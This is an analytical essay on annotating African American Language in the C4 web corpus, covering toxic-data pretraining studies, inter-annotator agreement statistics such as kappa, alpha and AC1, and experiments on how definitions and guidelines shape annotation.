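AAL speakers may object to a model using AAL without thinking less of the variety itself. For *Finding A Voice*, Finch, Paek and colleagues (2025) recruited university students who had grown up around AAL, still spoke it often and used it in at least three kinds of setting. The students judged 100 conversations between a user and a chatbot in a role such as doctor, teacher or shop assistant. Three language models each rewrote the chatbot's lines with low, medium and high amounts of AAL. Twelve students compared these nine versions with one in standard American English, which corresponds to WME here.

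The standard version scored best on every characteristic. Its lead was especially large on trustworthiness and "role appropriateness" (whether the chatbot behaved suitably for its job). The versions with the most AAL generally did worst. But the low and medium versions were rated about as inoffensive as the standard one, so the students did not find written AAL offensive in itself.

The results differed for speech. Eight students heard the chatbot's lines in an African American voice, with either standard wording or some degree of AAL, and compared them with a standard American voice. They preferred the African American voice with standard wording. They also rated the African American voice with a little AAL higher than the standard voice on warmth, similarity to themselves and willingness to engage, but again rated heavy AAL poorly. Deas and colleagues cite the study as evidence that African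 American users prefer chatbots that use WME. That is accurate for the written chatbots, but it omits the preference for a Black voice.

Finch and colleagues offer several explanations. The heaviest AAL versions imitated pronunciation by respelling more than three words per turn, which may have looked like caricature. The models were supposed to sound like a middle-aged African American woman, but annotators commented that most sounded like a young man. The students may also have been used to technology that speaks standard English. The first two explanations concern poor imitation, while the third fits Flores and Rosa's argument, since decades of products built around White speech can lead people to expect it. The study can't separate these explanations. It was also small, and the students read or listened to finished conversations instead of having their own.

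An annotator in the C4 study who shared these students' preferences might give a natural, harmless AAL text a low appropriateness rating, perhaps because a chatbot sounds false when it uses AAL. A developer who deleted the text because of that rating would be removing good AAL, and might leave the model worse at understanding the annotator's own speech. Deas and colleagues note in their ethics statement that users may need a system to understand AAL without wanting it to generate AAL.

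### From unfit to generate to unfit to include

The study's inference is brief. It describes a text as appropriate to generate and "thus appropriate to include in pretraining data". To use a low rating as a reason for leaving a text out, an auditor needs the negative version, which takes three premises:

1. The text is inappropriate for a model to generate.
2. Training on it makes the model likelier to generate it, or something similar.
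3. Developers should leave out any text that makes inappropriate output likelier.

Deas and colleagues do not state the third premise, which is the weakest. The positive version also has gaps. For example, a friendly message that contains someone's phone number may be appropriate in tone, but privacy is a good reason to keep it out of a corpus.

Whether the first premise is true depends on which of the four questions the annotator answered. If "inappropriate" means "not for an ordinary chat", the premise is true of much valuable text, including war reporting and court transcripts, but it is true of very little text if the word means "never, for anyone".

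Good evidence supports the second premise. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained billion-parameter models on C4 and added varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. When 4chan made up 10% of the training text, the model's toxicity score rose from 41 to 50 out of 100 on one test and from 31 to 46 on another. Rewriting abusive text can reduce toxicity. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, had a model rewrite hateful text to remove the abuse while preserving the meaning, then fine-tuned other models on the result. For GPT2-XL, an older model, the probability of at least one toxic answer in 25 attempts fell from 0.42 to 0.18.

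A model may still produce a kind of text that was left out of its training data, however. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that image generators produce more unsafe pictures as the unsafe share of their training data grows, but still produce some when that share is zero (9.6% of outputs in one version). Further training on pictures that four automated judges had all labelled safe then pushed the rate back up. Language models may behave differently, but this result is a reason not to treat a filtered corpus as a permanent safeguard.

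The language experiments also used large doses. AAL documents make up less than 0.1% of C4, so removing the poorly rated ones would probably do little to a model's overall toxicity. Removing them could have more effect on how the model writes AAL. If training text contains few examples of a variety and many of them are caricatures, the caricatures may shape how the model writes that variety.

The third premise leaves out what a model gains from text that it should not imitate. A model that has never seen an insult may fail to recognise one. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, tested a way to get this benefit without teaching the model to write such text. Training normally corrects a model when it gives the real next word a low probability. Their method skips this correction for words that a classifier marks as toxic.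 The toxic words remain visible, so the model still learns to use them to predict the harmless words that follow.

They applied this to the last four billion tokens of a small model's training, after replacing about 5% of the text with Reddit documents that had failed a toxicity filter. They measured understanding by how well a simple classifier could use the model's internal states to tell toxic comments from harmless ones. The model with no added Reddit text produced the least toxic output but was the worst at recognising toxicity. Ordinary training on the toxic documents improved recognition, which adding harmless Reddit sentences did not, but it also made the output much more toxic. The new method gave better recognition than ordinary training, with less toxic output.

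A second version of the method, which penalised the model for predicting toxic words, made it slightly worse at predicting harmless Reddit text. Toxicity classifiers often mistake AAL for abuse, so penalising the words they flag could also weaken a model's command of ordinary AAL.

Including toxic data in pretraining can even make the finished model less toxic. Li and colleagues applied several common treatments to their models after pretraining. The table shows toxicity scores out of 100 on ToxiGen, a set of prompts about demographic groups, where lower is better.

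| Treatment after pretraining | C4 only | With 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferred and rejected answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering shifts a model's internal activity away from a pattern associated with toxicity while it generates text. Li and colleagues argue that a model trained on more toxic text represents toxicity more distinctly, so steering can suppress it with less damage to the model's other abilities. The benefit levelled off or shrank when 4chan text made up much more than 10% of the training data. Strong steering also made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, though weak steering did not.

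They go too far in calling this a definitive answer on whether to filter toxic data, since the models were small and a commercial classifier, Perspective API, did the scoring. Other recent work favours acting on the data early. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) varied when safety-oriented data entered pretraining and found benefits from introducing it at the start or a fifth of the way through. Developers also continue to filter. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's makers removed sexually explicit and similar material from its pretraining corpus, then gave the model separate safety training.

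These results show that a text unfit for a model to generate can still be useful for training, so the third premise fails as a general rule. They don't show that developers should keep every offensive page, but an auditor who recommends removing a particular kind of text has to argue that its harm outweighs what a model would learn from it.

### A rap lyric from C4

Deas and colleagues quote a lyric from C4.EN in which a rapper taunts a rival. It contains a racial slur with one letter starred out, and it ends "You Aint Wettin Nobody You Canady Dry". "Wetting" someone means shooting them, and Canada Dry is a brand of ginger ale. The rapper is accusing the rival, who is presumably Canadian, of only pretending to be dangerous.

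The lyric is not polite. It is a taunt meant to humiliate someone, and a polite version would fail at that. An annotator who answers the first question gives it a 0.

Whether a model should produce the lyric depends on the user. It would be a bizarre reply to a question about tax. Someone who asks for a rap for a colleague's birthday probably wants the wordplay without the slur. A student who asks what "Canady Dry" means needs an explanation, which may require quoting the line. The student's case alone answers the third question, so an annotator who takes "ever" literally gives the lyric a 3.

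Whether the line is appropriate as training text is harder to decide. It gives a model an example of a slang term and a pun that depends on it. Without examples of this use of "wet", a moderation system could miss a real threat, and if it had learned only the violent meaning, it could mistake this taunt for one. But if a model's examples of AAL come mainly from lyrics like this, it may learn to associate AAL speakers with talking about guns and using slurs. Pretraining makes this worse because lyrics usually appear without any indication that they are from a song.

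A developer has other options besides keeping or deleting the lyric. The method of Wang and colleagues could let the model read the slur without learning to write it. The rewriting method of Shao and colleagues would work poorly for the lyric, because it chooses among rewrites partly by a toxicity classifier's score and partly by closeness in meaning, and neither criterion protects the rhyme or the AAL.

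A label might work better. In the comparisons by Li and colleagues, a method from Shrimai Prabhumoye and colleagues labeled each training text as toxic or non-toxic, then prompted the trained model for non-toxic text. This cut the ToxiGen score from 41 to 19 without removing any text. A developer could similarly label the lyric as a lyric, which would keep the pun and identify its language as performance. The label would help less if lyrics made up most of the AAL in the corpus, because the model would still have few examples of how AAL speakers talk when they aren't performing.

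## What agreement statistics measure, and how little data lies behind them

The C4 study's findings about agreement come only from texts that more than one annotator rated. For stereotype and appropriateness, the two questions with the least agreement, each pair of annotators seems to have shared about 14 texts. That is too few to distinguish no agreement from fairly good agreement.

### Kappa, alpha and rank correlation

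The simplest way to measure agreement is to count how often two annotators give the same answer. This overstates agreement when one answer is much more common than the others. Suppose two annotators each flag a random tenth of the texts as stereotypical. They will both leave a text unflagged 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and both flag it 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), so they will agree on 82% of the texts by chance.

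Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often each annotator uses each answer. If the two people in the example, whose chance agreement is 82%, actually agreed on 91% of the texts, kappa would be (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. A kappa of 1 means that they always agree, 0 means that they agree as often as chance predicts, and a negative value means that they agree less often than chance predicts.

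On a four-point scale, ordinary kappa counts a 2 and a 3 as complete disagreement, just like a 0 and a 3. Weighted kappa counts near misses as partial agreement. Deas and colleagues instead merged the four points into two (0 with 1, and 2 with 3) and recalculated kappa.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. The researcher decides how much each kind of disagreement counts. With squared differences, for example, a 0 against a 3 counts nine times as much as a 2 against a 3. Alpha also works with any number of annotators and with missing ratings, as James (2026) explains in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement statistics for language research. Alpha would have suited the C4 study, where one annotator did not finish and annotators rated a text for stereotype only if they had found AAL in it. For two annotators who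 rate everything using unordered categories, alpha and kappa are almost the same.

Spearman correlation ranks the texts by each annotator's ratings and measures how closely the two rankings match, from −1 for opposite orders, through 0 for no relationship, to 1 for the same order. Two annotators can have a correlation of 1 without giving any text the same rating, if one is always stricter. James therefore treats Spearman correlation as a measure of association rather than agreement.

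None of these statistics can show that the annotators are right. Three annotators who labeled every rap lyric a stereotype, and no other text, would have a kappa of 1 even if most of the lyrics were harmless.

### What the C4 scores show

The table gives the agreement scores that Deas and colleagues report, each averaged over the three possible pairs of annotators. "Support" appears to be the average number of texts that both annotators in a pair rated.

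| Question | Kappa, four points | Kappa, two categories | Spearman correlation | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness | 0.226 | 0.581 | 0.588 | 40.3 |
| Linguistic match (contains AAL) | 0.357 | 0.747 | 0.699 | 40.3 |
| Native speaker | 0.095 | 0.619 | 0.572 | 40.3 |
| Appropriateness | 0.101 | 0.188 | 0.336 | 13.7 |
| Stereotype | 0.009 | −0.021 | 0.083 | 13.7 |

Researchers often describe kappa values in words, but the words depend on which scale they use. *Inter-rater Reliability of 4-Item Arterial Doppler Waveform Classification System*, a medical study of how people classify blood-flow readings, applies two such scales side by side. The native-speaker score of 0.619 is "substantial" on the older scale, by Landis and Koch, and "moderate" on McHugh's stricter one. The human-likeness score of 0.581 is "moderate" on the first and "weak" on the second.

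The effect of merging the categories is more informative than the labels. For the native-speaker question, annotators rated how likely it was that an AAL speaker wrote the text, with four options from "very unlikely" to "very likely". Kappa rose from 0.095 to 0.619 when the two "likely" options counted as one answer and the two "unlikely" options as another. The annotators had mostly agreed on whether it was likely and differed in how sure they were. Kappa also rose a lot for human-likeness and linguistic match.

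For stereotype, merging did not change kappa. Taken at face value, the scores suggest that the annotators saw stereotypes in different texts. If they had identified the same texts as stereotypical but disagreed about how bad they were, merging should have raised kappa here too. Different thresholds, such as a strict annotator giving a 2 where a lenient one gave a 1, would not explain the low Spearman correlation (0.083), because the annotators would still have put the texts in a similar order.

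Appropriateness also has a low kappa after merging, but its Spearman correlation is 0.336, which suggests that the annotators partly agreed about which texts were more appropriate than others. Two people can rank texts in the same order and still have a low kappa. In an invented example, Ann and Ben rate eight texts for appropriateness from 0 to 3, and Ben's rating is always one point higher than Ann's.

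| Text | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's rating | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Ben's rating | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Ann and Ben put the texts in the same order, so their Spearman correlation is 1. They never give the same rating, so their kappa on the four-point scale is negative (−0.33). After merging the scale into two categories, Ann accepts two texts and Ben accepts six. They agree on four of the eight texts, a rate of 0.5. The agreement expected by chance is 0.375, so kappa is (0.5 − 0.375) ÷ (1 − 0.375), or 0.2.

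That is close to the real score of 0.188, but the C4 annotators only partly agreed on the order, so different thresholds can explain only part of their disagreement. Different thresholds would be unsurprising, since an annotator who took the word "ever" in the question literally would answer like Ben.

For *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) had six students rate requests to a chatbot as completely safe, uncertain but safe, uncertain but harmful, or completely harmful. The requests were hard to judge because the team chose ones that left an automatic classifier undecided. Of these requests, 225 received ratings from at least two students, which gave 945 pairs of ratings to compare. Both students chose "completely harmful" in 23.9% of the pairs and "completely safe" in 15.6%. When they disagreed, they usually chose neighbouring points on the scale. Kappa was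 0.55 after categories were merged.

Ferrao and colleagues describe these disagreements as falling between neighbouring categories rather than across the line between safe and harmful. That is a little generous, because the two "uncertain" categories are neighbours with that line between them, so a disagreement can be both. If about half of the ratings were harmful, a kappa of 0.55 means that two students disagreed about whether a request was safe or harmful in more than a fifth of comparisons. They evidently still had a similar idea of which requests were worse, whereas the stereotype ratings in C4 show little sign of a similar shared ordering.

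### About 14 texts per pair

Deas and colleagues do not define the support column. Its values are 40.3 and 13.7 in the preprint but 121 and 41 in the published version, three times as large. Three annotators form three pairs, so the larger numbers look like totals over the pairs and the smaller ones like averages.

The number of texts each annotator rated supports this reading. The three annotators rated 420, 420 and 299 texts, which comes to 1,054 different texts after subtracting 85 repeats. That total fits if the third annotator rated 35 of the 50 shared texts. The pairs would then have had 50, 35 and 35 texts in common, or 120 in all, one short of the published total.

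For stereotype and appropriateness, a text counts only if both annotators found AAL in it. Annotators found AAL in about a third of the whole sample, and a third of 40 is a little over 13, which is consistent with a support of 13.7.

The native-speaker score should rest on about the same number of texts per pair, since annotators also answered that question only after finding AAL. Yet the published table groups it with the two questions that everyone answered, which may be a formatting slip. If Deas and colleagues did use 40 texts per pair, they must have filled in an answer for texts without AAL, presumably "not a native speaker". Agreement that a text contained no AAL would then have counted as agreement about who wrote it, and would have raised the score. That would weaken the contrast between the native-speaker and stereotype questions, which is one reason to think that annotators were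 looking for more than exaggerated AAL.

Kappa is very unstable with a sample of only 14 texts. Suppose two annotators rate the same 14 texts and each flags a quarter of them as stereotypical, roughly the rate that the study reports for C4.EN. Chance agreement is then 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75, or 0.625. If one annotator changes one rating, observed agreement changes by one fourteenth, or 0.071, and kappa changes by about 0.19 (0.071 divided by 1 − 0.625). Agreement on nine of the 14 texts gives a kappa of 0.05, which is almost no agreement beyond chance, while agreement on twelve gives 0.62, which Deas and colleagues call substantial.

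A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range of values that fit the data. A common approximation, used in a study of hearing tests for infants, *Modified T2 Statistics for Improved Detection of Aided Cortical Auditory Evoked Potentials*, starts by calculating a standard error:

standard error = √[observed agreement × (1 − observed agreement) ÷ (number of texts × (1 − chance agreement)²)]

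The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of kappa. A kappa of −0.021 corresponds here to observed agreement of 0.617, which gives a standard error of 0.35 and an interval from −0.70 to 0.66. So for a single pair of annotators, the stereotype result is consistent with anything from strong disagreement to substantial agreement.

The next table applies the same formula to other questions, using shares that approximate the study's published results. The native-speaker question appears twice because its support is unclear.

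| Question | Kappa, two categories | Assumed share | Texts per pair | Rough 95% interval for one pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic match | 0.747 | A third contain AAL | 40 | 0.53 to 0.97 |
| Native speaker | 0.619 | Half by native speakers | 40 | 0.38 to 0.86 |
| Native speaker | 0.619 | Half by native speakers | 14 | 0.21 to 1.00 |
| Appropriateness | 0.188 | 29% inappropriate | 14 | −0.41 to 0.79 |
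| Stereotype | −0.021 | 25% stereotypical | 14 | −0.70 to 0.66 |

These intervals assume that support means the average number of texts per pair and that both annotators in a pair flag the same share of texts. The published shares are weighted estimates for C4.EN, so the shares among the jointly rated texts may differ. The formula also treats chance agreement as known exactly and works best with large samples, so it is only a rough guide for 14 texts.

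Averaging over three pairs narrows the intervals somewhat. If the pairs were independent, the interval for stereotype would run from −0.41 to 0.37. But each annotator belongs to two of the pairs, and the pairs rated many of the same texts. One unusual annotator or a few confusing texts could affect more than one pair's score, so the true interval is probably wider than that. The annotators are unlikely to have agreed about stereotypes as well as they agreed about AAL, but modest agreement is still possible.

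The data also don't show that the annotators agreed more about appropriateness than about stereotypes, since the intervals overlap almost completely. The Spearman correlation for appropriateness is just as uncertain. With 14 texts, a single pair of annotators would need a correlation of about 0.54 to pass the usual 5% significance test, well above the reported average of 0.336. A pattern like Ann and Ben's is therefore one possible explanation of the appropriateness ratings, which a larger sample might rule out.

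An average can also hide large differences between pairs of annotators. Scores of 0.50, −0.30 and −0.26 average −0.02, although one pair agrees fairly well. If one annotator found no stereotypes at all, two of the three scores would be 0 however much the other two annotators agreed, because anyone who gives every text the same answer has a kappa of 0 with everyone else.

*Yor-Sarc* (2026), which presents a dataset for detecting sarcasm in Yoruba, also used three annotators and reports the kappa of every pair as well as the average. It adds 95% intervals from bootstrapping, which repeatedly resamples the rated texts and recalculates kappa each time. The same figures for the C4 ratings would show whether the C4 result came from one unusual annotator or from all three.

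Many other projects leave out this information. James recommends reporting confidence intervals and cites a 2024 review of 591 language datasets, in which Jan-Christoph Klie and colleagues found that many papers report kappa without considering sample size or how common each answer is.

A more precise estimate would require many more shared texts. If a quarter of texts were flagged and kappa were near 0, each pair would need to rate about 160 texts with AAL to get an interval of about 0.2 on either side. Only about a third of the sampled texts contained any AAL, so the annotators would have to share roughly 480 texts, more than each of them received in total. Deas and colleagues had good reason to give their annotators different texts, since this provided more documents for estimating how common poor representations are, but it left little data on agreement.

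### When nearly all ratings are the same

Kappa can also be close to 0 when annotators give the same answer most of the time. This happened with *BanglaBBQ*, which tests how far language models rely on Bangladeshi stereotypes. Gomes, Rahman and colleagues (2026) showed annotators short scenes involving two people from different groups, each scene paired with a negative question, such as who was to blame. The annotators chose the group that most people in Bangladesh would think of, or answered that they couldn't tell.

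For the 71 English items about mental health, 90% of the answers named the group the writers had intended, but Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for three or more annotators, was only 0.021. When nine answers in ten are the same, chance agreement is about 0.82, only 0.18 short of perfect agreement. Judging by the published scores, the annotators' actual agreement was also about 0.82, because they almost never agreed on which items were exceptions.

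Gomes and colleagues therefore relied mainly on Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. That estimate falls when one answer dominates, and here it was only about 0.09. AC1 was 0.798, with a 95% interval from 0.70 to 0.88.

The choice of statistic can reverse a comparison of annotator agreement. Of the five stereotype categories in the English data, mental health had the highest AC1 and the lowest kappa. Age and political views had the lowest AC1, at 0.563, and the highest kappa, at 0.446.

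Which statistic is better depends on what the researchers want to know. Gomes and colleagues wanted to know whether people in Bangladesh recognised the stereotypes. When 90% of answers name the intended group, that is good evidence that they do, but kappa discards this evidence by treating the 90% as a base rate for guessing. An auditor of C4 usually wants to know which texts are stereotypical, so agreement on those few texts matters most. Two annotators who each flag 5% of a corpus as stereotypical, but never the same documents, will still agree on 90% of it.

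The same effect lowers kappa less in the C4 study. With a quarter of texts flagged, chance agreement is 0.625, so annotators have more room to do better than chance. Switching to AC1 would not make the stereotype result good evidence of agreement. Under the assumptions of the 14-text example, AC1 would be about 0.39, slightly below the 0.40 that two people would score if each flagged a quarter of the texts at random.

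### Comparing texts instead of scoring them

If annotators rank texts in the same order but have different thresholds, researchers can avoid the thresholds by asking them to compare texts. In best-worst scaling, an annotator sees a few texts at a time, usually four, and chooses the one with the most of some quality and the one with the least. Ann and Ben would disagree about how many of their eight texts were acceptable, but if they compared texts 1, 3 and 7, both would choose text 7 as the most appropriate and text 1 as the least.

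The two choices settle five of the six possible comparisons among four texts. If an annotator who sees texts A, B, C and D picks A as the most stereotypical and D as the least, then A ranks above the other three, and B and C both rank above D. Only the order of B and C remains unknown. Once annotators have judged enough overlapping sets, a program can combine the comparisons into a score for every text.

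Liu (2024) used this method for *Quantifying Stereotypes in Language*. The 2,976 sentences came from StereoSet and a similar collection called CrowS-Pairs, and dealt with race, gender, religion and profession. Two annotators judged 8,799 sets of four, so each sentence appeared about 12 times. Liu converted their choices into scores from −1, for little or no stereotype, to 1. Scores calculated separately for each annotator had a correlation of 0.896. Liu also split all the choices into two halves 100 times, and the scores from the two halves had an average correlation of 0.727.

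Both correlations are far higher than the 0.083 for stereotype in C4, but the comparison is unfair to the C4 annotators. Liu's scores combine many judgements of each sentence, which reduces the effect of any single decision, whereas the C4 correlation compares single ratings. Liu's sentences also came from tests of stereotyping and are much more explicit than most C4 texts. In addition, Liu had only two annotators, and their agreement is weak evidence of how a third would have ranked the sentences.

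For C4, best-worst scaling would probably help more with appropriateness than with stereotype. The appropriateness ratings show at least a hint of a shared order, which comparisons could measure regardless of how strict or lenient each annotator is. But if one annotator thinks of stereotype as mocking spelling and another thinks of it as talk about crime, they will choose different texts from the same set of four. Each annotator's ranking would be consistent, but the two rankings would still disagree. That result would show that the low agreement does not come from thresholds.

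It would also take more work. The roughly 360 C4 texts with AAL features would need about 1,060 sets at Liu's ratio of sets to sentences. Annotators would have to read more than 4,200 texts, counting repeats, and web documents are usually much longer than Liu's sentences.

Best-worst scaling alone also cannot produce a percentage like the study's 24.5%. An annotator who sees four harmless texts still has to call one of them the most stereotypical, so a high score means only that a text is more stereotypical than the others in the collection. To estimate how many texts are stereotypical, the researchers would have to choose a cutoff in the ranking, and the annotators might well disagree about where it belongs.

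## What changes when annotators are given definitions

If annotators understand "stereotype" differently, one remedy is to define it for them. Experiments on hate speech and media bias suggest that definitions can help annotators agree, but that a sentence or two is not enough, since a short definition can change people's answers without making them agree.

### Surveying opinions or applying a rule

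Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish descriptive annotation, in which annotators give their own view, from prescriptive annotation, in which they apply a written standard regardless of their own view. The terms come from linguistics, where descriptive work studies how people use language and prescriptive grammar sets rules for how they should.

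A descriptive dataset works like an opinion survey. Researchers can use it to find out which texts people disagree about, or to check whether users would accept a model's decisions. In one survey that Röttger and colleagues cite, people in eight countries all considered support for mass murder very harmful but disagreed widely about sexually explicit language.

A prescriptive dataset is for training or testing a system that has to follow one policy. Facebook's guidelines for its moderators, for example, were 300 pages long when a whistleblower shared them in 2021. A company with such a rulebook needs labels that match it, even if the annotators disagree with the rules.

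Disagreement in a prescriptive project is a problem to fix, because either someone misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines are unclear. When a project is descriptive, disagreement may be the main finding or a careless mistake, and researchers have no standard for telling which. Röttger and colleagues therefore argue that agreement scores in a descriptive project can at best show how subjective the task is, not how good the data is.

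They are most critical of projects that commit to neither approach. One hate-speech dataset they reviewed gave annotators 11 criteria, but one was whether a post used a "problematic" hashtag, which left annotators to decide what was problematic. The resulting labels are neither a proper survey of opinion nor the result of a consistent policy.

The C4 study is mainly descriptive, and Deas and colleagues regard the low agreement on stereotype and appropriateness as expected. But an annotator could read the stereotype question's hint about exaggerated or mocking AAL as one example among many or as a partial definition.

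The study also has too few annotators per text to serve as a survey. Röttger and colleagues estimate that capturing the range of opinion on each text takes dozens of annotators, if not hundreds. Most of the C4 texts had only one, so their ratings show what one AAL speaker thought of each text, but not how many others would agree.

### Sixty annotators and 200 posts

Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 crowdworkers in the UK into three groups of 20, each with ten men and ten women. Everyone labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful, but each group had different instructions.

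The descriptive group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The prescriptive group set aside their own feelings and followed detailed guidelines to decide whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. A control group also decided whether each post met the criteria, but had only a one-sentence definition, which described hate speech as abusive and targeted at a protected group, such as women, or at someone for belonging to one.

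| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| One-sentence definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The detailed guidelines produced high agreement, but the short definition did not improve it. The posts that divided the control group, which had the short definition, also didn't differ systematically from those that divided the descriptive group, so annotators in the control group seem to have kept using their own judgement. The short definition may have failed because it explained "hateful" largely in terms of "abusive", which needs as much interpretation.

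The guidelines probably raised kappa mostly by leading people to flag the same posts. Kappa also depends on how common each answer is, so the guidelines could have raised it by changing how many posts people flagged. This is unlikely, because the published figures imply that the less common answer made up about 17% of the labels in the group with guidelines and about 20% in the other two.

Röttger and colleagues deliberately chose only difficult posts, on which three earlier annotators had split two to one, so the kappa of 0.20 probably understates how much people agree about ordinary posts. The difficulty of the posts also makes the 0.78 more impressive. The experiment tested only one set of guidelines, so it can't show which parts of them mattered.

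The short-definition result is the most relevant to the C4 study. That study's hint about exaggerated or mocking AAL is even shorter than the definition that failed, so there is little reason to think it gave the three annotators a shared understanding of "stereotype".

### Different definitions, different averages

Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017) had also found, in an earlier experiment, that a definition could change answers without improving agreement. In *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, they asked 56 people about 20 tweets on Europe's refugee crisis. Twenty-five people saw Twitter's definition of hateful conduct above every tweet, and the other 31 saw no definition. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was between 0.18 and 0.29 across the groups and questions, and the definition did not consistently raise it.

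However, people who saw the definition wanted to ban 32.6% of the tweets, compared with 17.6% for those who didn't. Ross and colleagues conclude that people had partly adjusted their opinions to fit the definition. A simpler possible explanation is that people assumed any tweet that met the definition should be banned, because the definition was Twitter's own rule about what users may not post. They gave different answers to the questions about hate speech and banning in only 18 of 500 cases.

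In *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of a definition's focus and length separately. In their study, 354 people in the United States rated news articles for four kinds of bias on a scale from 1 to 6. For each kind, the team wrote three definitions with different focuses, each in a short and a long version, and showed each participant one of the six.

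The focus of the definition affected the ratings. The same 300 articles averaged 3.77 for linguistic bias when the definition was about word choice, 3.40 when it was about using grammar to obscure who did what, and 2.97 when it was about demeaning labels. The definition's length had much less effect. Long versions raised ratings for linguistic bias by about a quarter of a point and had no detectable effect on the other three kinds.

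People who read the same definition still often disagreed. Alpha was 0.56 for political bias, 0.18 for bias through missing context, 0.17 for linguistic bias and 0.11 for gender bias. The gender result is the closest to the C4 question because one of the three gender definitions was about stereotypical traits. Its 95% interval ran from −0.04 to 0.24, so agreement may have been no better than chance. However, most of the gender ratings were low, and this lack of variation can reduce alpha.

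The hint in the C4 question could therefore have affected how many texts the annotators rated as stereotypical without making them agree on which ones. If the hint had mentioned crime instead of mockery, the same three people might have rated a quite different percentage of the same texts as stereotypical.

The guidelines of Röttger and colleagues worked well, while the longer definitions of Wessel and colleagues did little. A likely reason is that the longer definitions only explained and illustrated the same idea further. Wessel and colleagues intentionally left out borderline cases and examples of what does not count, because these could have changed the meaning. Annotators disagree most about borderline cases, so guidelines that settle them should help more than guidelines that repeat the main idea. Neither experiment tests this explanation directly.

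### Very long rules, and agreement for different reasons

In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) of Cisco tried to settle as many borderline cases as possible. They used AI to help write a long document for each category of harmful conversation. The harassment document has over 300 lines, including rulings on matters such as criticism of public figures. They argue that nobody can keep so many rules in mind, so human annotators fall back on intuition, and that language models should apply the rules instead.

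Three human annotators and three language models labeled the same 392 conversations using the same documents. For non-violent crime, the humans failed to reach a unanimous answer in 30.1% of conversations, compared with 8.4% for the models. For harassment, the rates were 4.3% and 3.8%, a difference of about two conversations.

Models that agree may share a misreading. In 91 cases, most of the models disagreed with most of the people about the user's intent. Berlin and Swanda attribute these cases to two recurring human mistakes, one of which was putting a conversation under financial harm without considering that it also involved a crime. This assumes their document is the right standard, which is reasonable for a company enforcing its own policy. But in an audit of how AAL speakers see a corpus, a person who departs from the document may have noticed something it left out.

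Annotators can also reach the same label by applying different rules. In *Let Guidelines Guide You*, Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues (2024) gave two pairs of annotators the same 200 sentences and 12 guidelines for telling subjective sentences from objective ones. One pair labelled each sentence directly, as is usual, and later said they had consulted the guidelines mainly for difficult sentences. The other pair recorded only which guidelines applied to each sentence, and the researchers derived the labels from those records.

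The two annotators who recorded their guidelines chose different ones for 115 of the 200 sentences, but still gave the same label to 66 of those. By these figures, they agreed on the label for about 151 sentences, and had used different guidelines for more than four in ten of them. An agreement score based on labels alone would not show this. Recording the guidelines took about two and a half hours per 100 sentences, compared with one hour for ordinary labels.

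### A written standard for web pages

*Towards Safer Pretraining* is the closest prescriptive counterpart to the C4 study. Mendu, Yenala and their Microsoft colleagues considered five kinds of harm: hate and violence, ideological harm (such as misinformation), sexual content, illegal activities and self-inflicted harm. For each kind, a page is Toxic if it promotes the harm, Topical if it discusses the subject neutrally, and Safe otherwise. For example, a history of riots in the United States is Topical, and a guide to buying drugs on the dark web is Toxic.

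The Topical category is for texts that mention something harmful without endorsing it, a case the C4 instructions left open. The team introduced it because filters that only separate safe pages from toxic ones can remove useful material, such as medical articles about preventing suicide.

The team used OpenAI's GPT-4 Omni to search a million random Common Crawl pages for anything remotely connected to the five harms, which left about 50,000 pages. The team selected 491 pages that covered all five harms and included some unrelated material. The two in-house experts who labeled them each had more than five years' experience assessing such content, and their agreement (alpha) was 0.77.

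The team then used these labels to develop a prompt for GPT-4 Omni, with instructions and examples for applying the taxonomy. Of the pages the model labeled Toxic, 87% were toxic according to the experts, and the model found 79% of the toxic pages. For hate and violence, these two figures fell to 73% and 61%. Many of the errors involved pages that only report a hateful statement or a violent incident, which the Topical category is meant to distinguish from toxic pages.

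The same prompt also worked much less well with other models. Gemini 2 Flash found 55% of the toxic pages, Gemma 2 27B found 23%, and a version of DeepSeek's R1 found 3%. The team had tuned the prompt for GPT-4 Omni and expected other models to do worse. The newer models that Berlin and Swanda tested applied the pair's long documents much more consistently. Still, a standard that seems clear to one person or model may not be clear to another.

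GPT-4 Omni then used the prompt to label a million pages each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb, another filtered web corpus.

| Corpus | Toxic | Topical |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 4.1% | 3.4% |
| C4 | 2.1% | 6.8% |
| FineWeb | 3.9% | 10.6% |

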